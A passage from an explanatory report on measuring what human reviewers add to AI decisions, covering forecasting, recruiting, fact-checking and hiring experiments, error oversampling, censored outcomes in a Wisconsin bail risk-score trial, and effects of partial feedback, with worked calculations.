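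| New AI papers | 55% | 322% | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Dollar against rouble | 15% | 70% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The good assistant was more accurate than the poor one on all six questions, but the people who used it were more accurate on only three. Their average error was 0.68, compared with 0.64 for people who used the poor assistant, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did better than the control group, whose average error was 0.89.

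Schoenegger and colleagues attribute the similar averages mainly to the Bitcoin question. Some participants seem to have confused the network's computing rate with the price of a bitcoin, and their forecasts were far too low. People with the poor assistant were less likely to make this mistake. Without that question, average error was 0.40 with the good assistant, 0.47 with the poor one and 0.67 in the control group. The researchers removed the question after seeing the results, so this comparison is weaker evidence that better advice helped. People with the poor assistant also did better than those with the good one on the share index and flight questions.

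People may have ignored advice that was obviously wrong. The poor assistant forecast nearly six times the true number of migrant arrivals, yet the people who used it did about as well as the control group. But participants could ask the assistant anything, and its answers varied between conversations, so many may never have seen that forecast.

The experiment can't give a human marginal value because the published scores for people and for the assistants are on different scales. It also had no human-alone arm, and the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out that AI assistance made people's forecasts worse.

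### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A better-known experiment on advice quality seems to show that a more accurate AI can make people perform worse. In a study Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported in 2022, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Some had an AI that was right 85% of the time, some had one that was right 75% of the time, and some had none. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application. In *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick presents the study as a warning that people with very good AI stop paying attention and make worse decisions.

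Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different conclusion from the same results. He calculates the recruiters' accuracy from the regression table in Dell'Acqua's paper:

| AI given to recruiters | AI-alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Human marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 72.3% | none |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75.4% | +0.4 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | −10.6 |

The recruiters' accuracy was about the same in all three groups. Those with the better AI did slightly worse than those with the worse AI, but both groups did slightly better than recruiters with no AI. Human marginal value was 11 points lower with the better AI than with the worse one, because the AI improved and the recruiters' decisions didn't. Collins argues that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply accepted its recommendations. They lost accuracy by overriding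 the AI too often, so he recommends removing people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the differences between the groups. The recruiters read descriptions of their AI that differed in several ways. The better AI was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". The result that favoured the worse AI used a score based on the recruiters' confidence, and it only just reached statistical significance. Collins expects that a repeat would find no difference in accuracy, but he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

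A two-by-two design could show whether the wording of an AI's description affects recruiters' effort. Half the recruiters with each AI would read the enthusiastic description and half the cautious one, and both descriptions would include the AI's true accuracy figure. If the wording did affect effort, a company could keep the better AI and describe it differently.

### Human judgment at each level of AI confidence

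Researchers can also use a single AI to measure what people add at many levels of advice quality, because most systems are more certain about some cases than others. Agarwal and colleagues did this in a 2024 fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In the first stage, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements from a database of claims based on Wikipedia. They could search the web, and they saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

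Overall, participants were right on 73.5% of statements. Following the AI every time would have given 73.3%, so human marginal value was only 0.2 points. This average conceals large differences between statements:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI-alone accuracy | Human-with-AI accuracy | Human marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | −3 |
| 33% | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | +12 |
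| 57% | 57% | 64% | +7 |
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | −2 |

The AI-alone column follows from the AI's calibration. If the AI gives a statement a 24% chance of being true, calling the statement false is right 76% of the time. The next column comes from a smooth curve that the researchers fitted to about 45,000 judgments. People improve on the AI only when its estimate is between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would do better to follow the AI.

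The curve also predicts how well other ways of dividing the work would perform, provided that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. A second stage tested these predictions with 2,000 new participants:

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | | 73.3% |
| People decide everything | No estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | AI's estimate | 72.3% |
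| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | No estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | AI's estimate | 74.9% |

People's marginal value was minus 1 point when they decided every case and saw the AI's estimates, compared with plus 0.2 in the first stage. It was plus 1.6 when they decided only the uncertain cases. Dividing the cases also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting zero seconds for each statement the AI decided.

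### Why showing the estimate added so little

Seeing the AI's estimate raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 points when they decided every case, but by only 0.2 points when they decided just the uncertain ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate is most useful when the AI is confident, and in those cases the AI does better without a person.

People's accuracy on uncertain cases depends little on the exact estimate. Suppose they receive 100 statements, half rated 50% likely to be true and half rated 65%. According to the first-stage curve, people who see the ratings will be right on about 62% of the first half and 67% of the second, an average of 64.5%. People who know only that about 57% of the batch is true will be right on about 64%. The ratings therefore improve accuracy on these statements by half a point. Since people decide fewer than half of all statements, the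 gain across all statements is about a quarter of a point.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a more elaborate system, a statistical model that combined the AI's estimate with the answer of a person who had seen it. The model was right on 75.3% of statements, only 0.4 percentage points more than dividing the cases between people and the AI.

Unlike the radiologists described earlier, the fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence nearly the right weight but treated their own as much stronger than it was. When the researchers fitted a similar equation to the fact-checkers' answers, the weight on the AI's evidence was 0.8, compared with 0.26 for the radiologists, and the weight on the fact-checkers' own evidence was 1.6. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the slight underweighting of the AI would raise it by 0.1. They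 suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may misjudge their own abilities but trust outside advice, though two experiments with different tasks are not enough to establish this.

Showing people the AI's estimates reduced their effort by about a tenth, judging by how long they took and how often they looked for outside sources. This had little effect on the quality of their own evidence.

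One prediction was clearly too low. The curve implied that people who saw no estimates would be right on 67.3% of statements, but they were right on 68.9%. This is probably because statements that are easier for the AI are also slightly easier for people, so people's accuracy doesn't depend only on the probability they see.

### Projecting the result to a newer model

Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to forecast what people would add to a better AI. They kept the 2024 participants' accuracy at each level of AI confidence and replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, this model was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements.

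| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with search |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that people should decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain over letting the AI decide everything | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

People would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but most of these are close to the limits of the useful range, where people barely outperform the AI. Nobody has tested people with the newer model on this task, and the calculation assumes that they would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024.

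Errors in the reference standard also matter more as the AI improves. The researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If a person disagrees with the AI on such a statement, the study may count this as a helpful override even though the person corrected nothing.

### Changing the rule behind the recommendations

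In the experiments so far, better advice means advice that is more often right. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) shows that people can make better decisions with a recommendation rule that is less accurate by itself.

In their hiring game, 1,083 online participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, some good and some bad. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Participants could see a chart showing which combinations of job and type were good. Someone who made the best use of the job alone, or of the type alone, would judge 76% of applicants correctly.

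The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four recommendation rules or to a control group with no recommendations. All four rules advised against hiring type A and in favour of hiring type D, but they differed from each other on the remaining types.

| Rule | Types B and C | Type E | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | None | None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate by itself | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
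| Designed for sales and communications | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% |
| Most accurate by itself, with gaps | None | Hire | 78.8% |
| Designed for sales and communications, with gaps | None | Don't hire | 80.1% |

The second rule worked best because of how it treated type E applicants. Most of them were good, so an algorithm that makes the decisions should hire them. But many of the good ones were engineers, whom participants already knew they should hire. Most of the other type E applicants were bad. Advising against type E therefore helped participants with the applicants they were unsure about, and they could override the advice for engineers.

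The figures in the paper imply that this rule would be right on 72% of applicants if people followed it exactly. Participants who used it were right on 81.6%, so their marginal value was 9.6 percentage points. Participants who used the rule that was most accurate by itself had a marginal value of only 0.2 points. The researchers assigned the rules at random, so the difference in marginal value is an effect of the rule.

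A company that removed the people would also switch to the most accurate rule, which is right on 76% of applicants. The participants added 5.6 points compared with that rule. Using the 72% rule as the AI-alone arm would overstate the case for employing people, just as a badly chosen cut-off would.

A perfect reasoner using the last rule in the table would be 96% accurate, but participants still reached only 80.1%. Many may not have understood the advice, since 376 of the 961 who received recommendations got at least one question about their own rule wrong. The differences between rules were clearer among those who answered every question correctly.

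The researchers could design these rules because they had invented the applicants and knew which ones people would recognise as good. For real tasks, McLaughlin and Spiess propose using records of the mistakes people make without advice. The algorithm recommends the opposite decision where people are wrong often enough that reversing their decisions would help on average, and otherwise makes no recommendation. If a security team's analysts handle malware alerts well but often misjudge login alerts, it might advise them only on the login alerts. The simplest version of the method requires knowing what would have happened under either decision, but an employer seldom knows how an applicant it turned away would have performed.

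### When a study contains too many AI errors

To study how people handle wrong advice, researchers often show them more AI errors than they would meet in practice. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), each of 26 participants saw 16 cases, 6 of which the AI got wrong. Some participants predicted people's incomes, and others guessed professions from short biographies. The AI systems were right on 80.8% and 75.4% of test cases, but on only 62.5% of the cases that participants saw. Chen and colleagues included extra errors instead of training a worse AI because a worse AI's errors would not resemble those of a system people would really use.

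Oversampling makes people appear to add more than they would at work, because it gives them more errors to correct and fewer right answers to spoil. Suppose a study uses 100 alerts and the AI is wrong on 50 of them, although its error rate in use is 10%. The analysts correct 20 of the 50 errors, or 40%, and change 5 of the 50 right answers to wrong ones, or 10%. Applying these rates to 100 alerts with the real error rate reverses the conclusion:

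| | In the study | In use |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 50 | 10 |
| Helpful overrides | 20 | 4 |
| Harmful overrides | 5 | 9 |
| AI-alone accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Human-with-AI accuracy | 65% | 85% |
| Human marginal value | +15 | −5 |

Reweighting does the same thing case by case. Each case's weight is its type's share of cases in use divided by that type's share in the study. Here, each alert the AI got wrong has a weight of 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2, and each alert it got right has a weight of 90 ÷ 50 = 1.8. Helpful and harmful overrides balance at an AI error rate of 20%, so these analysts would add value only above that rate. Even the milder oversampling of AI errors in the income task would make them look helpful. They would appear to add 8.8 points at that study's error rate of 37.5%, but they would lose 0.4 points at the AI's real error rate of 19.2%.

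The correction works only if the errors in the study are a random sample of the AI's real errors. If researchers pick striking ones, people will correct more of them than they would at work. Missed intrusions and false alarms also need separate weights if analysts catch one more reliably than the other. Researchers must also know the AI's real error rate, which requires reliable answers for a representative sample of everyday alerts.

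Reweighting can't correct for changes in behaviour. Analysts who notice that the AI is wrong half the time will override it more often, so both override rates in the example may be higher than they would be at work. This is less likely in the study by Chen and colleagues because participants weren't told whether their answers to the 16 cases were right, but people can notice some errors on their own. Researchers can test for this effect by randomly assigning one group to see cases with the real error rate and comparing how often each group overrides right and wrong answers.

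Oversampling errors can also make the final estimate less precise. In the example, the standard error of the reweighted marginal value is about 3.9 points with 50 errors among 100 alerts and about 3.2 points with 10 errors, as in real use. Most of the uncertainty comes from how often analysts change the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and a study with 10 errors includes 90 right answers on which to measure this. The most precise mix would have about 15 errors. A study with 50 errors is better for learning which of the AI's mistakes analysts can catch, but a team deciding whether to keep analysts on the queue should test them on something close to its normal mix of alerts.

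## When the decision hides the outcome

Researchers who run an experiment on past cases usually know the right answer for each one, so they can score every decision. At work, the decision often determines whether anyone finds out if it was right. An analyst who blocks a connection, for example, never sees what it would have done.

Outcome censoring, which statisticians also call the selective labels problem, occurs when a decision determines whether the people scoring it can see its outcome. Censored feedback occurs when the people deciding see the results of only some of their decisions, or only part of a result. They may then draw the wrong lessons about the AI or themselves. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a researcher may know the outcome of every past case but show participants only some of those outcomes.

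Other outcomes are missing only because they haven't happened yet. Waiting can reveal these, though it can't show what a blocked connection would have done. Researchers need to wait long enough. If they count a closed alert as correct when no intrusion comes to light within 30 days, they will score the closure as correct even if an intruder stays hidden for 90 days. They also need to follow all cases for the same length of time. If the AI-alone arm ran a month after the human-with-AI arm and researchers scored both on the same day, the AI would look better simply because harm had had less time to appear.

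### Why the visible cases mislead

Bail decisions show the problem. After an arrest in the United States, a judge may release the person on a promise to return to court or require cash bail, which is money the person must deposit to go free. Records later show whether someone released on a promise reoffended, but nobody can see what someone given cash bail would have done without it. Some people pay and go free, but their records show only how they behave with their money at stake.

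Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 similar cases. In 700 of each judge's cases, the person is harmless, meaning they would not reoffend if released on a promise. In the other 300, the person would reoffend.

| Judge | Harmless people released | Harmful people released | Correct among released | Harmless people given cash bail | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 560 | 140 | 80% | 140 | 280 |
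| Strict | 190 | 10 | 95% | 510 | 520 |

A researcher who scores only the released cases will prefer the strict judge, even though that judge makes almost twice as many errors overall. The last two columns show why, but no court has the records to fill them in.

The same thing happens when researchers score an AI system on the cases it let through. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulated a lender that learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. In one simulation, the model's first training data contained nobody from a certain group who had repaid a loan. The model rejected everyone in that group, about 15% of applicants, and never collected the data that would have corrected it. On the visible cases, its AUC was 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a model that started with representative data. On a fair sample of all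 applicants, its AUC was 0.660, compared with 0.756 for the other model.

Researchers can fill some of the gaps by using an expert panel's verdicts, auditing a random sample of dismissed alerts, or comparing strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases more or less by chance. They can answer one important question without any of these methods by running a randomised trial.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

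*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial from Dane County, Wisconsin. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that uses a person's age and eight or so facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of committing a new crime, each on six levels, and flags a risk of violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, the county's term for release on a promise.

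For a randomly chosen half of hearings, the judge received the score and the recommendation. In the other half the same judge decided without them, but the researchers still calculated what the recommendation would have been. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper under the same title, give the number of cases in each group:

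| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Release | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The score influenced the judge. Decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and in about 76% when the judge could. The rate of cash bail barely changed, at 25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it, so the score mainly affected who had to pay.

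To find out whether these changes were improvements, the researchers needed three assumptions:

1. The score affects what people do after the hearing only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told someone about a high risk rating and that person behaved differently as a result.
2. The choice of hearings in which the judge sees the score has nothing to do with the cases themselves. Random assignment guarantees this.
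3. Every case has some chance of landing in either arm. Here the chance was 50%.

The method also requires that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept only first arrests to make this more plausible. Even so, a judge who sees the score in half the hearings may learn what it tends to flag and apply that knowledge in the other half, which would make the two arms look more alike than they should.

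The method also works when the judge relies on private information as well as the recorded facts.

### How to compare two error rates that nobody knows

A judge can make two kinds of error: releasing a harmful person, or requiring cash bail from a harmless one. Court records show the first kind but not the second. Let N be the unknown number of harmless people among 1,000 cases. Every harmless person whom the judge does not release must pay bail, so

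needless bail = N − harmless people released

errors = harmful people released + N − harmless people released

Suppose that per 1,000 cases, the judge without advice releases 140 harmful and 560 harmless people, and the judge with advice releases 120 harmful and 570 harmless people. Then

errors without advice = 140 + N − 560 = N − 420

errors with advice = 120 + N − 570 = N − 450

The researchers assigned cases to the arms at random, so N is the same in both, apart from chance. Subtracting one line from the other cancels N and leaves 30 fewer errors with advice: 20 fewer harmful releases and 10 fewer harmless people who had to pay.

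The records do limit what N can be. At least 570 people must be harmless, because the judge with advice released that many, and at most 860 can be, because the judge without advice released 140 harmful people. The error rates could therefore lie almost anywhere, but the difference between them stays the same:

| Harmless people per 1,000 (N) | Errors without advice | Errors with advice | Difference |
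|---|---|---|---|
| 570 | 150 | 120 | −30 |
| 700 | 280 | 250 | −30 |
| 860 | 440 | 410 | −30 |

The argument still works when one error is worse than the other. If a needless bail decision costs w times as much as a harmful release,

change in cost = change in harmful releases − w × change in harmless releases

In the example, the change is −20 − 10w, so the advice helps whatever the weight. If the advice had instead made the judge harsher, with 20 fewer harmful releases but also 10 fewer harmless ones, the change would be −20 + 10w. The advice would then help only if needless bail is less than twice as bad as a harmful release.

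The result is less precise than with complete records because, by chance, the arms will contain slightly different numbers of harmless people. With 1,000 cases in each arm, the standard error of the difference is about 32 errors per 1,000, so an apparent fall of 30 could easily be due to chance. If researchers could see every outcome and N were 700, the standard error would be about 20. Without complete records, they would need roughly 8,800 cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 30 per 1,000, about 2.6 times as many as with complete records.

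### What the score did for the judge

The outcome in the Dane County analysis was whether the person committed a new crime. Showing the judge the score made no detectable difference to the overall error rate, harmful releases or needless bail, and it had no clear effect among men, women, white people or non-white people.

Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could still have missed a useful improvement of 2 or 3 percentage points. With about 945 cases in each arm, a rough calculation gives a standard error of 3 to 4 points before adjusting for case characteristics. The data are also interim, covering about 40% of the cases enrolled, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

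They also looked for cases where the judge should see the score. The best rule they found shows it only when a person has high ratings on several risks. Compared with never showing the score, this rule would lower the error rate by about 1 percentage point.

In all these figures, whether a decision is correct depends on what the person would do if released on a promise. Requiring bail from someone who would reoffend either way therefore counts as correct, even though the bail prevented nothing. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that accounting for what the person would do under each decision would generally require stronger assumptions.

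### Randomising the person instead of the advice

The Dane County trial randomised the advice, so it measured augmentation. An organisation could use the same algebra to measure human marginal value by randomising human review of the AI's decisions. This is an inference from the algebra that the trial did not test, although Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a study could include an AI-alone arm.

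Suppose a security team randomly divides 2,000 alerts into two equal groups. In one, the AI system escalates or closes each alert and its decision takes effect. In the other, an analyst sees the AI's decision and can change it. Investigators examine every escalated alert and establish whether it was a real intrusion, but nobody examines the closed ones. The hidden quantity is now I, the number of real intrusions in each group:

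errors = false alarms escalated + I − intrusions escalated

| | False alarms escalated | Intrusions escalated | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 40 | I + 40 |
| AI with analyst | 58 | 46 | I + 12 |

The analyst prevents 28 errors per 1,000 alerts, so her marginal value is 2.8 percentage points. The team can calculate this without knowing how accurate the AI is. If a missed intrusion is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, she prevents harm equal to 22 + 6 × 20 = 142 false alarms. But most of that total comes from 6 additional intrusions, and two random groups could easily differ by that many.

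The assumption that review matters only through the decision may also fail here. If the analyst attaches notes that help investigators find evidence they would otherwise miss, more of the alerts she escalates will be identified as intrusions. That may be a real benefit, but it would invalidate the calculation, because the investigators would be using a different standard in each arm. To prevent this, the team could hide her notes from the investigators who establish whether an alert was real.

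### When the AI never decides alone

Many organisations can't let an AI system's decisions take effect without review. In Dane County, the law left every decision to the judge, so the trial had no arm in which decisions were based on the score alone. The researchers could calculate the score's recommendation for every case, but when the judge decided differently, they couldn't observe what would have happened if the recommendation had been followed.

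Where the judge and the score agree, replacing one with the other changes nothing. The comparison depends on the cases in which they disagree. Suppose that among 1,000 cases there are 300 of these:

- In 200, the judge released the person and the score recommended cash bail. The records show that 140 of these people were harmless and 60 reoffended. The score would therefore have made 140 errors here, and the judge made 60.
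- In 100, the judge required cash bail and the score recommended release. Nobody knows what these people would have done.

If all 100 were harmless, the score would have been right about every one of them and the judge wrong. If all 100 would have reoffended, the reverse is true. These extremes give bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data:

| Score compared with judge | If all 100 were harmless | If all 100 would have reoffended |
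|---|---|---|
| Harmful releases | −60 | +40 |
| Needless bail | +40 | +140 |
| All errors | −20 | +180 |

The score would certainly require needless bail more often than the judge. It may or may not make more errors overall, and a larger sample with the same pattern of decisions wouldn't settle this. Which of the two is better again depends on how serious each error is. At best, the score prevents 60 harmful releases and adds 40 needless bail decisions, so the judge is certainly better if needless bail is more than 1.5 times as bad as a harmful release.

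The results in Dane County were similar. The score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%, and would have caused clearly more needless bail. It might have caused either more or fewer harmful releases than the judge, since the bounds included both. Overall, the evidence favoured the judge without the score when a needless bail decision was weighted at least 1.78 times as heavily as a harmful release. When the two errors were weighted equally, the test didn't show which was better. The score was not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100. The results were similar when the score was compared with the judge who could see it. The judge's marginal value was therefore clearly positive for avoiding needless bail but uncertain for overall accuracy.

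Having two arms helped narrow these bounds. Without the score, 9.4% of all cases were ones in which the judge required cash bail but the score would have recommended release. The outcomes hidden in those cases would alone make the bounds on the difference in error rates about 19 points wide. With the score, the share was 7.4%. Random assignment makes the people whose release the score would recommend similar in both arms, so the arm that released more of them gives information about the other. This shrinks the bounds to 15 points or less.

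This calculation works for any system that can produce a decision from the same records. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried it on Llama 3, an open language model, and found that the model would also have required more needless bail than the judge. The 2024 version of their paper already included a language-model comparison, so the result may not hold for current models. Testing a newer model would not require a new trial.

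### Assumptions that replace the bounds

Bounds can be too wide to guide a decision, so researchers often narrow them with an extra assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) examines what researchers can conclude with and without such an assumption. It studies which algorithms offer the best available combinations of accuracy for two groups and fairness between them.

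One option is to assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with visible outcomes are no different from those with hidden ones. Researchers can then give more weight to visible cases that resemble the hidden ones. Liu and colleagues show how to estimate the best combinations exactly and attach margins of error.

This assumption is a poor fit for measuring what a person adds. If an analyst knows which staff are at a trade fair, the alerts she closes will be safer than those she escalates, even if the records are identical. Treating the two groups as alike assumes that she had no private information, but the study set out to measure that information.

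Liu and colleagues also show what can be concluded without any assumption about why outcomes are missing, using one measure of accuracy and one of fairness. They test whether the algorithm in use could be among the best under at least one possible set of hidden outcomes. If it couldn't, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the hidden outcomes are. The comparison can be clear even when neither algorithm's score is, because the same hidden outcomes affect both, much as in the bail trial.

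The paper is a preliminary draft that doesn't yet apply its tests to real data, and it compares algorithms with one another, not with people. The tests would help an organisation choose the AI system for the AI-alone arm, but they don't measure what a reviewer contributes.

### What people learn from partial results

Hidden outcomes also affect the people making the decisions. An analyst who escalates an alert that the AI recommended closing soon hears from the investigators if she was wrong. If she closes an alert that the AI recommended escalating, she may never find out whether she was wrong. After a few months she will know about her false alarms but not her missed intrusions, and she may conclude that closing alerts is safer.

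Experiments on stock control show how people judge from such incomplete records. A shopkeeper who sells all 100 of her newspapers knows that at least 100 people wanted one, but not how many more did. *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments* (Feiler, Tong and Larrick, 2013) found that people in this position rely too heavily on the figures they can see, and calls this error censorship bias.

Feiler's doctoral dissertation, *Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments* (2012), describes an experiment from the same line of research in which 108 students estimated the average daily demand for a newspaper. In each of 30 rounds, they saw how many copies the company had sold and whether it had sold out. Daily demand followed a normal distribution with a mean of 575 and a standard deviation of 100. Participants knew the standard deviation and that the mean was between 400 and 800, and they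 earned more for accurate estimates. The experiment varied how many copies the company stocked.

The average sales in this table follow from the distribution, and the estimates are the participants' own.

| Average stock | Rounds in which the company sells out | Expected average sales | Participants' average estimate of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 643 | 25% | 560 | 568 |
| 575 | 50% | 535 | 548 |
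| 507 | 75% | 493 | 530 |

All three estimates were below the true mean of 575, and they fell further below it as more demand was hidden. Participants guessed higher than average sales, so they understood that sales understated demand, but they corrected only between a third and a half of the gap. Their estimates did not clearly improve over the 30 rounds.

This experiment meets the standard that Hullman and colleagues set for calling a judgment flawed. Participants had the information they needed, because a statistical formula that used the same sales figures produced estimates close to the true mean at every stock level. When the company sold out in half the rounds or more, participants' final estimates were clearly lower than the formula's.

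A security team that can investigate at most 20 alerts a day has the same problem. If 35 alerts deserve investigation one day, its records will show only 20. Analysts who judge the threat level from those records will tend to underestimate it, even if they know about the limit.

### Partial feedback when there is nothing to learn

In the newspaper experiment, participants had to infer demand from what they saw. In *Observation Bias*, Rudi and Drake (2014) tested whether partial feedback changes decisions even when people know the true demand distribution. With that knowledge, an ideal decision-maker would ignore the feedback.

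Their participants were logistics students in Norway who had just attended a 90-minute lecture on the problem. They ordered stock for 50 rounds, knowing that demand had a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 400. Each item sold for 12 euros, and unsold items were worthless. Half the participants paid 3 euros per item, which made it worth ordering more than average demand, and half paid 9 euros, which made it worth ordering less. Within each half, some saw the actual demand after every round, while others saw only their sales and whether they had run out. The analysis covers 269 of the 310 participants. Most of the others didn't finish in time.

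The extra cost is the expected cost per round, in euros, above that of always ordering the best quantity.

| Cost per item | Best order | Average order, demand visible | Average order, only sales visible | Extra cost, demand visible | Extra cost, only sales visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 euros | 730 | 837 | 690 | 468 | 276 |
| 3 euros | 1,270 | 1,081 | 964 | 705 | 1,077 |

Participants who saw only sales ordered 146 fewer units of the expensive item and 117 fewer of the cheap one. Rudi and Drake suggest that unsold stock makes a stronger impression because participants see exactly how much they wasted but not how many sales they missed.

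The lower orders hurt participants who should have been ordering more. For the expensive item, hiding the demand lowered costs by 192 euros. About 165 euros of that came from people changing their orders less from round to round, not from understanding the problem better. People who saw the full demand kept reacting to it, although past demand gave them no new information. Hiding the demand raised costs by half for the cheap item, so an experimenter who looked only at costs for the expensive item might wrongly conclude that hiding outcomes improves judgment.

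The two experiments show that feedback can change decisions in a consistent direction. In an experiment on AI advice, researchers could mistake that change for an effect of the advice. Neither experiment involved an AI system, so they don't show how partial feedback affects people's use of AI advice.

### Outcome feedback and synergy

Most experiments on people and AI avoid censored feedback by giving no feedback at all. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the typical study also had just one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Berger and colleagues compared the experiments that did give feedback, which came from 10 papers, with the rest to see whether feedback goes together with synergy. The table gives their estimates of how people with AI compared with the better single arm:

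| Experiments | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all experiments, the difference between having and not having feedback was a Hedges' g of 0.34 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.69). The data are only 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't, which is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger for experiments in which the AI explained its answers, where g was 0.60. Without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no sign that feedback mattered. They suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

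The positive figure for explanations with feedback rests on 24 of the 370 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. No study in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The experiments with feedback may therefore have had better results because they used different tasks or AI systems. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study features one at a time, but they still describe the results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

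Average scores may also hide learning within a study. Only 3 of the 10 papers examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. Berger and colleagues looked at three studies with data on individual cases and found that people learned to follow a more accurate AI only when the task gave them useful clues about when to do so.

### Choosing the feedback in an experiment

An experimenter should choose which results participants see, how much of each result they see, and how soon, based on the question the experiment is meant to answer. To predict how analysts will perform in their current jobs, an experiment should show them only what they would see on the job, such as the results of escalated alerts a day later. To find out how much they could contribute if they learned from every case, it should show them every result.

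When feedback depends on participants' decisions, the arms can also differ in how much feedback they get. Suppose analysts without AI escalate 300 of 1,000 alerts and analysts with AI escalate 150. If participants see results only for the alerts they escalate, those without AI get twice as many chances to learn. A difference between the arms then combines the effect of the AI's advice with the effect of learning. In a laboratory, experimenters can separate the two by adding groups to both arms that see results for the same fixed set of alerts, whatever they decide.

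Studies that publish a human marginal value should therefore also report the feedback rule, the number of results that participants in each arm saw, and separate scores for early and late cases. For example, analysts who see every result might raise their marginal value from 1 point in the first 50 alerts to 5 points in the last 50, while analysts who see results only for escalated alerts might stay at 1 point. A company that never checks its closed alerts should then expect 1 point. The other 4 points are an estimate of what it might gain by checking them and telling its analysts what it finds.

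## Evidence from working organisations

In a laboratory, experimenters decide what people see and how to score them. In working organisations, customers, regulators and staff targets also affect what a person adds to a decision. A few organisations have let researchers randomise people's role or the advice they received. Many more keep records of when staff overrode a system, but these records are harder to interpret.

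### A banker's final say

An experiment at a German savings bank measured a person's effect twice, first on investment advice and then on the customers who received it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trained a neural network to predict whether personal loans would default, using seven facts about each loan and borrower. Then 27 bankers, given the same seven facts, each assessed ten loans before and after seeing the AI's risk rating. Two of each banker's recommendations were drawn at random, and the banker earned 10 euros for each one that proved right.

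After seeing the rating, the bankers agreed with the AI's recommendation on 70% of loans. Their recommendations were right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice. But the published test is consistent with the bankers being right anywhere from roughly 8 points less often to 2 points more often than the AI, so they may have made the advice noticeably worse.

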